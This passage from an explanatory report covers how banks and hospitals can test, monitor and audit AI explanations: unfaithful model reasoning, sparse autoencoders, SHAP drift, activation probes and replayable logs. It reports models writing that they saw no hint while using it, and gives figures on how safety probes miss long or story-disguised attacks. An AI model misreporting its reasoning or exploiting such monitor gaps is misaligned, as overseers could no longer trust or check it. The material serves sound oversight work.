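*Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which its written reasoning acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A validator therefore can't take a rate measured on one kind of input and apply it to another, even within one model. *Lie to Me* also cites a study that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though that study tried only one type of hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reported cases in which models wrote that they saw no hint in the question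 while demonstrably using it. Some developers have reported that their own models' stated reasoning has become harder to rely on.

Asking the model to explain itself afterwards does not solve the problem. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own answers. The models improved a lot, but only to about the level of a stronger outside model that read the same conversation. In a second experiment, two small models learned to predict each other's behaviour as well as their own. The researchers found no sign that a model had special access to its own workings. If that holds for larger models, a bank that asks its model why it recommended refusal learns roughly what it would learn by asking any capable model to guess.

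A bank can use its own task to measure how often a model's stated reasons omit a decisive factor. It could take 200 applications, add or remove a single fact such as the applicant's postcode, and run each version several times. If the recommendation changes in 40 cases and the memo mentions the postcode in ten of them, the stated reasons left it out in 75% of the cases where it mattered. The other 160 cases should not count because the postcode did not affect the recommendation, so the memo had no need to mention it.

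### Studies on financial and medical language models

*Beyond the Black Box* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to trading, sentiment analysis, bias detection and the reduction of false statements. In sentiment analysis, the method could show how a model interprets an ambiguous headline such as "Lender closes 40 branches to cut losses". If a feature for job cuts is active and one for cost savings is not, an analyst can strengthen the second and see whether the model's classification becomes positive. The paper does not highlight credit decisions, which would be harder to study this way because the analyst needs to know the legal reason for an outcome, not just whether it was favorable.

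*Beyond Label Attention* (2024) tests whether features affect the output of a model that assigns diagnostic and billing codes to clinical notes. The researchers switched off features and measured how much the probability of the correct code fell. The drop was large, and about 500 features accounted for much of it.

The autoencoders had to be trained a second time because the first set had learned from filler tokens, which only pad texts to equal length, and had produced many medically irrelevant features. Retraining did not change the ranking of the compared methods, but it did change the features. A hospital that had stored explanations based on the first set would have had to explain old decisions using features that the researchers no longer trusted.

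*PSF-Med* studies how a model may change its answer about the same scan when someone rewords the question, a fault that clinicians could easily run into. The researchers chose the layer whose activations best predicted these flips, then used autoencoder features from that layer to study them. A hospital can test its own model for this fault without interpretability tools by rewording a few hundred questions. The features become useful afterwards, when a developer wants to know what the rewording changed in the model.

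*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) had clinicians who work with Doctolib, a health technology company, review the feature interpretations for a medical search tool. Their approval can show that the labels make medical sense, but only an intervention can show that a feature affected which documents the search returned. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) is relevant to regulators as well as developers. To test for such bias, an auditor could look for features that respond to a patient's race, and could also change the race stated in the record and compare the answers. The second test doesn't require access to the model's weights, and a court could follow its result.

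### How these explanations measure up to the six criteria

| Criterion | Feature from a sparse autoencoder | Model's stated reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | In part; the label is approximate and the reconstruction loses information | Unreliable; it can omit the input that decided the answer |
| Stable | Depends on the autoencoder's training data, size and layer | Can differ each time the model runs |
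| Reproducible | Yes, if the institution keeps the input and the weights of both networks | The stored text stays the same, but a rerun may produce other reasons |
| Traceable | To one token and one layer of one model version | To one logged answer |
| Checkable | Only by someone with the model's weights | By anyone who can edit the prompt and run the model again |
| Intelligible | To specialists; a tidy label hides its error rate | To almost anyone, which makes errors persuasive |

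Many banks and hospitals have no access to a model's activations, so their main obstacle is checking the results. An institution that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can red-team it with interpretability tools, but it must also vouch for a second network that no one validated when the institution approved the model. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, need less compute for monitoring.

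### From a lead to a reason

Suppose a bank uses an open-weight model to draft recommendations on loan applications, and a validator notices that a feature labelled "money sent abroad" is often active in the refusals. To test whether foreign transfers affect the recommendation, she takes one refused applicant's statements, replaces the foreign recipients with domestic ones and runs each version 30 times. The model recommends refusal in 24 runs on the original and in 9 on the edited version. The foreign transfers influence the model's recommendation, and this conclusion holds even if the feature's label is slightly wrong.

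She might have thought of foreign transfers without the autoencoder, so it is worth recording which leads came only from the tool. In the CHIVE experiments, a full automated investigation cost about $1 to $2. At that rate, a bank could examine 500 refusals by prompt edits alone for $500 to $1,000, without model weights or an interpretability team.

The finding can justify withdrawing the model, changing the prompt or checking for discrimination by national origin, but it can't serve as the certified reason for this applicant's refusal. The model recommended refusal in nine of the 30 runs without foreign transfers, so some of the 24 refusals would probably have happened anyway. Nobody can tell whether the decision in her letter was one of them. A US lender must still give her specific and accurate reasons, whether or not SR 26-2 covers the model.

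A lender can avoid the problem by using the language model only to extract figures from the statements and a scorecard to make the decision. A clerk can then compare each figure with the page it came from, and the validator can recompute the score. Interpretability tools help the lender find out why the model misreads certain statements, but the reasons the lender gives the applicant don't depend on these tools.

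## Monitoring explanations and model internals in production

A lender that uses a language model to extract figures and a scorecard to make decisions has to monitor both after launch, because applicants change, data suppliers revise their definitions, and vendors update their models. Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, outputs or reasons. A lender can detect drift in a credit model's reasons by comparing new SHAP shares with stored ones. For a language model, an institution with access to the activations can attach a probe trained to detect one property, such as an invented fact.

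### Comparing new attributions with a baseline

The lender first stores a baseline, such as the SHAP shares of the 10,000 applicants on whom it validated the model, along with the reference and settings used to compute them. Each month it computes the shares of new applicants in the same way and compares the two distributions for each input.

A common measure of the distance between them is the population stability index (PSI). The lender sorts the shares into B bands and calculates:

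$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{B} (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here p_i is the proportion of baseline applicants in band i, and q_i is the proportion of new applicants in that band. A band adds nothing if its proportion has stayed the same, and a positive amount if its proportion has risen or fallen.

| Utilisation's share of the score | Baseline | This month | Added to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
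| Below 0 points | 40% | 25% | 0.071 |
| 0 to 10 points | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| 10 to 20 points | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Above 20 points | 10% | 25% | 0.137 |
| **Total** | 100% | 100% | **0.228** |

The lender also needs a threshold. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* treats a PSI above 0.20 as substantial drift, though it applies that threshold to inputs rather than attributions. By that standard, the lender should investigate.

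An analyst can begin by rerunning some of the baseline applicants through today's system. If their shares differ from those on file, something in the software has changed, such as the model version, the reference or a data conversion. If the shares match, the cause is in the new applications. She then checks whether utilisation itself has changed and whether one product, branch or data supplier accounts for the change. She records the cause and the decision, even if the decision is to do nothing.

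### Steady scores with different reasons

The credit model in the earlier example adds 0.5 points of risk for each percentage point of card utilisation and 10 points for each missed payment. The reference is the average applicant, with 60% utilisation and 0.5 missed payments. Suppose the refused applicants change between January and June:

| Average for refused applicants | January | June |
|---|---|---|
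| Utilisation | 70% | 90% |
| Missed payments | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Risk score | 60 | 60 |
| Share of utilisation | 5 | 15 |
| Share of missed payments | 20 | 10 |

The main reason in a typical letter has changed from missed payments to utilisation, but a chart of average scores wouldn't show this. If the lender counts defaults over 12 months, it can't measure the model's accuracy on the June applicants until the following June. It might then find the same AUC, say 0.78, for both groups.

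The June letters may be correct, because households may have come to rely more on their cards. But the credit bureau may also have stopped reporting payments less than 60 days late, in which case the model has lost information and the letters leave out what would have been the first reason. The lender needs the alarm in June so that it can tell these cases apart while it can still correct the letters.

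*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) constructs a synthetic case in which changes in the inputs' contributions cancel out, so the prediction stays the same. A detector that compares attributions picks up these changes.

Some commercial tools compare only the ranking of the inputs. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a measure called normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which equals 1 when the live ranking matches the one from training. It takes each input's attribution in the training data, a(f), and discounts it according to the input's rank in the live data:

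$$\mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum in the training order}}$$

In the example, the January order gives 20 + 5/1.58 = 23.2 and the June order gives 5 + 20/1.58 = 17.6, so the NDCG is 0.76. If utilisation had risen to 15 while missed payments stayed at 20, the order would not have changed and the NDCG would have been 1. A lender that prints up to four reasons with every refusal should therefore monitor the distributions as well as the ranking.

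### Hospital cases

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, tracked a boosted-tree model from Southampton General Hospital's emergency department before and during the Covid-19 pandemic. The model predicts at triage whether a patient will need admission. Its AUC was 0.856 on 37,367 attendances before the pandemic and 0.826 on 4,726 attendances during it. In the first weeks of the pandemic, the weekly AUC did not drop significantly, but the attributions had already changed. Respiration rate and means of arrival counted for more, and the recorded complaint counted for less.

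SHAP values were larger on average during the pandemic because more of the patients who came needed admission. To compare an input's relative weight from week to week, the researchers divided the size of each SHAP value by the total for that patient.

The study used past records, so it can't show that a monitor would have helped staff. Simpler figures had also changed by then. Fewer patients came, fewer of them walked in, and the hospital admitted a larger proportion. The hospital also learns quickly whether it admitted a patient, so it can track accuracy every week, which a lender can't do with defaults. But accuracy figures can mislead, as when the model's average precision rose during the pandemic only because admissions had become more common.

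Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, applied Shapley values to a model's error instead of its output. Each input gets a share of the error, and an input with a positive share makes the predictions worse. They trained a model to predict how long hospital procedures would take, using the first year of a dataset of 147,000 procedures, then simulated its use over the next three years. Partway through, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not noticeable in the overall error, but it clearly changed the share for room 6.

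The same charts revealed a real, unnoticed problem, a temporary fault in the hospital's records system that affected the input for general anaesthesia. They also showed that an input for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, at first improved the model's predictions but gradually began to worsen them as technology and staffing changed. The method requires the true outcome of every case. A hospital knows the length of an operation the same day, but a lender would have to wait a year for the equivalent chart.

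### False alarms from drift monitors

Many of the changes that an attribution monitor detects do not harm the model's performance. At Southampton, the importance of respiration rate also peaked in December 2019, possibly because of the flu season, while the model's accuracy held steady. Duckworth and colleagues suggest that a hospital could use such a peak as an early sign of respiratory illness in the community, but it would have been a false alarm if used as a signal to retrain the model. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) explains that a shift in an important input can be a misleading warning, because the model may be robust to it.

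A monitoring alarm can matter to a lender even if the model still predicts default as well as before. For example, if a data supplier has redefined "missed payment", the standard phrase in the lender's letters to applicants may no longer describe the input.

Small samples can also cause false alarms. The infection study compared 93 episodes from 2024 with 177 earlier ones. If it used ten bands, chance alone would produce an average PSI of about 9 × (1/93 + 1/177), or 0.15, and about one input in five would exceed the 0.20 threshold without any real change. With 1,000 new applicants and a baseline of 10,000, the same calculation gives 0.01. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* plots an input's monthly importance for each of five splits of the data, so readers can see how much of a change could be noise.

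Running more tests also produces more false alarms. A lender that tests 20 inputs every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will get one a week on average. If it acts only when the same input raises an alarm two weeks in a row, and the weeks are independent, it will act on two or three false alarms a year, but it will notice a real fault a week later. Under SR 26-2, banks are expected to monitor their models, but they make such choices themselves.

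### What a probe reads and how it learns

A linear probe takes a token's activations at one layer, usually several thousand numbers, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here x is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers run labelled texts through the language model, store the activations, and adjust w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible, without changing the language model.

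Developers experiment to choose which layers a probe reads. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports its best results from reading every layer at once.

The main advantage of probes is that they need little extra computation, because the language model computes its activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all the layers of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running the text through a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

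A high probe score means that the model's activations resemble those of texts someone labelled as harmful. It does not identify what in the text caused the score, so a bank that freezes a customer's payment after an alert based on the score still needs a person to find the reason in the text.

### Scoring a long text

A probe scores every token, but the institution needs one verdict on the whole text. Suppose a score above zero counts as harmful, and a 1,000-token message contains 20 consecutive tokens about fraud that score 5 each, while the rest score −1. The mean is −0.88, so a probe that averages over the message misses the fraud. Taking the highest score would catch it, but would also flag a harmless message in which one stray token scores 5. Averaging over each run of ten tokens and taking the highest average avoids both errors in this example. The message about fraud scores 5, and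 the harmless message scores −0.4 because the stray token is averaged with nine neighbours at −1.

The method matters most for long texts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that were mostly computer code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They also tested them on harmful requests that another model had disguised as stories.

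| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Probe that adds up the highest scores from 20 scoring heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
| Attention probe over runs of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
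| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

A probe that a hospital tests on short questions could therefore miss nearly everything when applied to whole patient records. Training on long texts also fixed the problem, but cost 22 times as much. None of the probes handled disguised attacks well, and the language model missed a fifth of them.

Kramár and colleagues recommend using a probe to decide the clear cases and sending only the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. Their findings informed the probes that Google has since put into its public Gemini products.

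Anthropic's system also has two stages. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025, in a trial alongside the existing service. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system ultimately flagged 0.05%. Testers found one serious weakness in roughly 1,700 hours of trying to defeat it. The system was built to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so these rates don't carry over to a bank's chatbot. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 uses the same two-stage design against cyberattacks.

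### High-stakes requests, invented facts and private data

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise messages where a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o generated the training messages, and the tests included real medical records and doctor–patient conversations. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language-model monitor caught 55%, but used up to a million times as much computation. Adding 32 labelled messages from the setting where the probe would be used improved it significantly, and a hospital could label that many in an afternoon. These results may overstate how well the probes would do in production, because the researchers removed messages whose stakes were ambiguous, and a live monitor has to score those too.

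In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag made-up names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. On long answers to medical questions, a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B caught 65% of the invented items and wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine ones. A version that also adjusted the language model caught 71%. In an answer with 20 genuine items and two invented ones, a clinician would see, on average, two false flags and between one and two correct ones. The researchers consider this performance insufficient for high-stakes use.

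Their probes also aren't designed to catch a false link between two real things, such as a real drug paired with another drug's dose. The labels came from a language model with web search, which caught 81% of the errors the researchers had planted and wrongly marked 16% of unchanged items. The version that adjusts the language model gives validators more work, because the bank or hospital is then running a different model from the one it approved.

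A model's confidence, meaning how probable it rated the words it wrote, is easier to obtain than a probe's signal and may work as well in some settings. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compares the two. Confidence was as good or better at every scale above 410 million parameters, a small size today, and using the probe's signal to correct errors failed in all seven models. The clearest remaining use for a probe is to stop an answer before the model writes its first word, when there is no output to measure. Obeso and colleagues found that the probe did far better on long answers, but on short trivia answers from a smaller model, an uncertainty measure slightly beat the linear probe (AUC 0.94 against 0.92). A developer should therefore test the confidence score first, on texts as long as those its users will see.

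Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a probe that detects names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. Goodfire trained it on invented messages to avoid using customers' real data, a constraint that banks and hospitals share. The probe reads sparse autoencoder features from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. It reached an F1 score of 96%, against 51% for prompting the same model to find the data, and was 10 to 500 times cheaper than larger models with comparable accuracy. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it also reports that a smaller text classifier trained for the task did as well at finding exact matches and better at partial ones.

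Rakuten's probe reads a second model that processes the same messages as the model that answers customers. A bank that buys its main model from a vendor can do the same with an open-weight model, but the probe then detects properties of the text and does not provide information about the vendor's model. Obeso and colleagues offer some support for this approach, since probes on one model also detected facts invented by other models, usually with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower.

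### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alerts when harm is rare. Suppose a service handles a million interactions a day and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The probe detects 95% of harmful interactions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A second check, such as a language model, then reviews the flagged interactions and keeps 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones.

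| | Harmful | Harmless | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All interactions | 1,000 | 999,000 | – |
| Flagged by the probe | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Kept by the second check | about 903 | about 200 | 82% |

At three minutes per alert, people would need about 547 hours a day to review the probe's alerts and about 55 hours to review those the second check keeps. The second check also discards some real cases, so the system misses about 98 harmful interactions a day instead of 50.

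The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how rare harm is. If only 1 interaction in 10,000 is harmful, fewer than 1% of the probe's alerts are correct, and the second check raises this only to 31%. McKenzie and colleagues tested on sets that were half high-stakes, so the share of correct alerts in such a test would be a poor guide to the share in a bank's own traffic.

The 82% figure also holds only if the second check is as accurate on the probe's mistakes as on ordinary traffic. Those mistakes are harmless texts that look harmful, so the second check can misjudge them too. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts but 14% of harmless questions about security. At 14%, the second check would still flag about 1,400 harmless interactions, and only 39% of the final alerts would be right. A bank therefore has to measure the second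 check's accuracy on cases that its own probe has flagged.

### Auditing a monitor

An auditor needs to know a monitor's alert threshold, why it was chosen and who approved it. Kramár and colleagues published reasoning that an auditor could check. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic and 5 for missed attacks, so one percentage point of false alarms counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. That may suit a service where attacks are very rare, but a hospital looking for invented drug doses would probably want different weights. In most of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of a public collection of chats. This fixes the rate of alerts on such traffic, but someone still has to measure how much harm the classifier misses.

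The auditor also needs the test data and its labels. Kramár and colleagues drew their training, threshold-setting and test prompts from different sources, so that a probe could not score well by recognising familiar material. She should check that the test includes the institution's own texts, at their real length and in the languages its customers use. She must also be able to measure what the monitor misses. In the example, only about 1 in 20,000 unflagged interactions is harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 has about a 5% chance of containing even one. Planting several hundred known harmful cases in a test copy of the system gives a much better estimate of the miss rate.

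An auditor would want to know how many alerts were raised and reviewed, how long the reviews took, what they found, and what staff did about the confirmed alerts. If validation predicted that 82% of alerts would be right and reviewers confirm 40%, harm may be rarer than expected, the second check may work worse on live traffic, or tired reviewers may be dismissing real cases. To test the last possibility, the auditor should have someone else review a sample of closed alerts without seeing the first verdict. If someone raised a threshold shortly after the review queue grew, the auditor should also ask why. How far back these checks can go depends on how long the institution keeps its alerts.

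Retraining dates matter for attribution monitors as well as probes, because each new baseline can hide drift. Suppose utilisation's average share of attribution rises by one point a month, and individual shares follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. A lender that compares each month with the one before gets a PSI of about 0.01 every time, but comparing the data after six months with the original baseline gives a PSI of about 0.36. The lender should keep the validated baseline until it validates a new model, and record who replaced the baseline and why.

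The bank has to revalidate a probe after every update to the underlying model, because the probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one version. The same position in the activations can represent something different in a new version, so an old probe may return normal-looking scores that are meaningless. The bank can check for this with a fixed set of planted cases, as it would for the language model itself, and should retrain the probe before switching versions if it catches fewer of them. If a vendor hosts both the model and the probe, the bank can't inspect either, but it can submit the same cases after each update and count how many the vendor's system stops.

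## Keeping explanations that an auditor can replay

A lender that monitors its current model closely may still be unable to explain a letter it sent two years ago. Since then, it may have replaced the model and updated the reference, and the applicant's card balance will have changed. To check the old decision, an auditor needs a record complete enough to replay it, which means running the decision again and comparing the results.

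### The record for one decision

The earlier applicant used 80% of her card limit and had missed two payments. At 0.5 points per percentage point of utilisation and 10 per missed payment, she scored 60, above the cut-off of 30, so the lender refused her. The lender's record of that refusal would need eight fields.

| Field | Entry for this applicant | Question an auditor can't answer without it |
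|---|---|---|
| Input as received | Credit bureau file with a $4,000 balance, a $5,000 limit and two missed payments | Did the lender start from correct data? |
| Features as computed | Utilisation 80%, missed payments 2 | Did the software convert the data correctly? |
| Model and code version | Model 3.2, its software libraries, the cut-off of 30 | Which model refused her? |
| Explanation method | SHAP, with the average applicant as reference, the sample size and the random seed | Can anyone compute the same reasons again? |
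| Output | Score 60; shares of 15 for missed payments and 10 for utilisation | Does the replay match what the system computed at the time? |
| Reasons shown | Full text of the letter, version of the reason-code table | What did the lender tell her? |
| Human action | A loan officer confirmed the refusal and noted why | Did a person decide, and on what grounds? |
| Time | When each step took place | Which policy applied, and did the explanation exist before the letter went out? |

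Lenders may keep only the computed features because raw files are bulky, but an auditor then can't check whether the features were computed correctly. Suppose an applicant's stored utilisation is 80%, but the software skipped a second card in her bureau file with an unused $5,000 limit. Her true utilisation was 40%, which is below the average applicant's 60%, so it should not have counted against her. A replay that starts from the stored 80% would reproduce the error.

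A language model needs a longer record, including the prompt, the settings and any documents it retrieved. The checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes whether the log identifies each outside AI component, its version and its output. For agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging every tool call with its parameters and outcome, as well as the plans the agent rejected. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when several agents share a task, no single log contains the whole decision. A bank therefore needs to use the same case number for an application in every system.

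A log can also be wrong from the start. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 recorded runs of AI agents on invented financial tasks. For one provider, the logs listed the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, as zero. The software had never sent that setting, so the models ran at the provider's default. When the software could not read a model's decision, it filled in a standard one, and the logs did not mark these cases. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) treats whether a record preserves what actually ran as separate from whether repeated runs agree. A bank can test its logging by comparing a few log entries with the requests that left its network.

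Software can make later changes to the log detectable by giving each entry a hash, a short code computed from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits an old entry, its hash and all later ones no longer match. The lender could hide an edit by recomputing the whole chain, so an outside party should hold a copy of the latest hash. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that tamper-evident logs are older than today's AI systems. Protecting a log from undetected edits doesn't make its contents informative. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the letter of the EU AI Act's recording duty and still fail to support human oversight.

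### One replay, step by step

The auditor retrieves the applicant's record and checks that the hash of the archived model file matches the one in the log. She recomputes utilisation from the bureau file and gets 80%, then runs the model and gets a score of 60. Using the recorded reference, she gets shares of 15 for missed payments and 10 for utilisation, which match the shares on file.

But the letter lists utilisation first. The auditor tries the other reference the lender has used, the average approved applicant, and gets 25 for utilisation and 18 for missed payments, which matches the letter's order. The letter software evidently used a different reference from the one in the record, so she should ask for every letter that this version of the software produced.

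She needs rules for classifying differences before she starts, or the lender can argue afterwards that each one is harmless.

| Result | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Same score and reasons, apart from rounding | Nothing |
| Harmless difference | Two reasons with nearly equal shares swap places | Count how often it happens |
| Wrong record | The letter used a reference other than the recorded one | Correct the record and look for other affected letters |
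| Wrong decision or reason | The recomputed score is 28, but the lender refused her | Reconsider the application and send a correct notice |
| No result | The lender no longer has the model | Count it as a failure |

The last rule matters most, because a lender could otherwise improve its results by losing records.

### What gets in the way

Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the total. Thinking Machines, an AI company, gives an extreme example in its post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. New software or a different processor can change the order. The effect on a credit score is usually too small to notice, but if a decision tree splits at 60% utilisation, applicants at 59.9999999% and 60% go down different branches. Lenders can archive the software environment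 along with the model and rerun old cases after every upgrade.

If an explanation method draws samples, the auditor needs the seed and the reference cases to replay an explanation, and even then a new software version may draw different cases from the same seed. The auditor can instead repeat the explanation 100 times with fresh samples. If the first reason in the lender's letter ranks first in 95 of those runs, the letter is plausible. If it ranks first in only three, the lender needs to explain the discrepancy. Exact methods for tree models avoid this problem. *VeriX-Anon* (2026) uses exact SHAP values as a fingerprint for data, because anyone who has the same data recovers the same values.

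Language models are harder to replay. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely token, so its answer should never change. Thinking Machines sent one prompt to a model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The answers differed because servers process several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. With modified software, all 1,000 answers were the same, but in a separate speed test on a smaller model, the work took 42 to 55 seconds, up from 26. A bank can accept this slowdown if it runs its own model, but it can't control the batches in a vendor's service.

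Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, ran five models on financial tasks, 16 times per condition. At a temperature of zero, two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters always repeated their output, while one with 120 billion did so in 12.5% of runs. The researchers conclude that smaller models suit regulated work better. Five models is a small sample for that conclusion, and the researchers work at IBM, which makes one of the two consistent models. A small model can also repeat the same error in every run, such as misreading a payslip.

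An auditor may not need a replay to match the original output exactly. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) feed a model's finished answer through a trusted copy of the model, using the original random seed, and check each token against the one the copy would have picked. Over 98% of tokens match when the provider has run the promised model. The test detects a heavily compressed substitute almost perfectly from 300 tokens. The auditor needs the weights, so the method suits open-weight models, or an authority that holds a copy entrusted to it by the vendor.

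An auditor replaying an agent's run also has to decide whether to compare only the decisions or the tool calls too. In one of Khatchadourian's set-ups, the agent made the same decision in every run on 84% of cases, but the same sequence of tool calls on only 26%. In one case, it quarantined a trade with a negative price in all three runs but recorded a call to escalate the trade to a person in only one. Comparing decisions alone would have missed this difference. The auditor should also give the agent the stored tool responses instead of live ones, because data such as a customer's risk rating may have changed since the original run. If the agent requests something it did not request in that run, there will be no stored response, so the auditor also needs a rule for such cases.

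When a vendor withdraws a model, nobody outside the vendor can rerun it. A bank that stored the model's output can still replay every later step, which is enough if the model only extracted an income figure for a scorecard. If the model itself recommended refusing credit, the bank can show an auditor the stored recommendation but can't rerun the step that produced it.

Duties to delete data limit how long firms can keep these records. EU data protection law requires firms to keep personal data no longer than necessary and lets people ask for erasure, with exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims. The EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months (*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, 2026). Under Regulation B, US lenders must generally keep consumer applications, and any stated reasons for a decision, for 25 months. A lender that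 deletes its logs after six months may therefore meet the EU AI Act's minimum but have no logs to show a court in the third year. Lenders should set a retention period for each type of decision, based on how long people can bring claims, and record each deletion so that an auditor can distinguish it from accidental loss.

The reference cases are also real people, whose data may have to be erased. Suppose the reference consists of 100 customers with an average utilisation of 60%, and the lender erases the data of one who used her whole limit. The average falls to 59.6%, and the applicant's share for utilisation rises from 10 to 10.2, which can reorder two nearly tied reasons. A lender can avoid this by using a fixed set of artificial reference cases from the start. Lowenstein Sandler recommends designing models so that developers can remove one person's data without retraining from scratch.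 This helps with erasure, but removing the data produces a new model, and the lender needs the old one to replay earlier decisions.

### Storing the explanation or computing it later

Some lenders might prefer to store only the inputs and the model, and compute explanations on request. Suppose the applicant complains a year later, after the lender has updated the average applicant it uses as a reference. That average applicant now uses 40% of their credit limit and has missed one payment, so the shares are 20 for utilisation and 10 for missed payments. The lender would name utilisation as the main reason, although its system ranked missed payments first when it refused her. The new explanation correctly compares her with this year's applicants, but it was not the basis for the letter she received. The gap is wider with a language model, because asking it a year later why it recommended refusal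 produces newly written text.

The lender should therefore store the explanation at the time of the decision. Twenty shares take up about 160 bytes, so a million decisions need about 160 megabytes. A stored explanation may have come from the wrong model or a faulty script, which an auditor can detect by recomputing it. If the two versions differ, the lender should still keep the stored one, because it is evidence of what the lender relied on.

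An auditor can also use the time field to find explanations that came from the wrong model. If the lender computes explanations in an overnight batch and updates the model at 6 p.m., the afternoon's refusals get explanations from a model that did not make them.

### What 59 correct replays show

An auditor can't replay every decision. Suppose a lender refused 100,000 people last year, and she draws 59 of them at random and finds that all 59 replay correctly. If 5% of the refusals were faulty, the chance of drawing 59 sound ones would be

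$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

If 5% of the refusals would fail a replay, the chance that 59 chosen at random would all replay correctly is about 0.049. An auditor who replays 59 without a failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the refusals would fail. With 58 replays the chance would be 0.051, which is just too high. To show that fewer than 1% would fail, she would need 299 replays with no failures.

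An auditor who wants to allow for one failure needs a sample of 93 and has to choose that size in advance. If she instead draws 59 and adds 34 more only after finding one failure, she would pass a lender with a 5% failure rate about 7.5% of the time.

Even if fewer than 5% of 100,000 records are faulty, thousands of people may be affected. The faults may also be concentrated in one group. If every refusal from a particular branch is faulty, and the branch accounts for 2% of the total, a sample of 59 has a 30% chance of containing none of them. The auditor should draw separate samples from small groups that matter. She should also compare the number of records with the number of letters sent, because a sample can't include a decision that nobody logged.

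A correct replay also doesn't show that the stated reason was true. If the reason-code table translates "weekend spending" as "insufficient income", every replay will reproduce the same false letter. Replay doesn't replace the faithfulness tests described earlier, so a lender needs both.

The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of a language model. If 16 runs give identical answers, the model could still give a different answer up to 17% of the time, at 95% confidence.

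### Checking a model that the lender keeps secret

So far we have assumed that the auditor has access to the model. If a lender refuses to provide it, as CK's credit scorer did, an outsider can check an explanation in three ways.

Under supervised access, the auditor works on the lender's own system, with a confidentiality agreement and somebody watching. She can run any test, but she has to trust that the lender has loaded the right model. She can rescore past applicants and compare the model file's hash with the one in the log. Every audit needs skilled staff on both sides.

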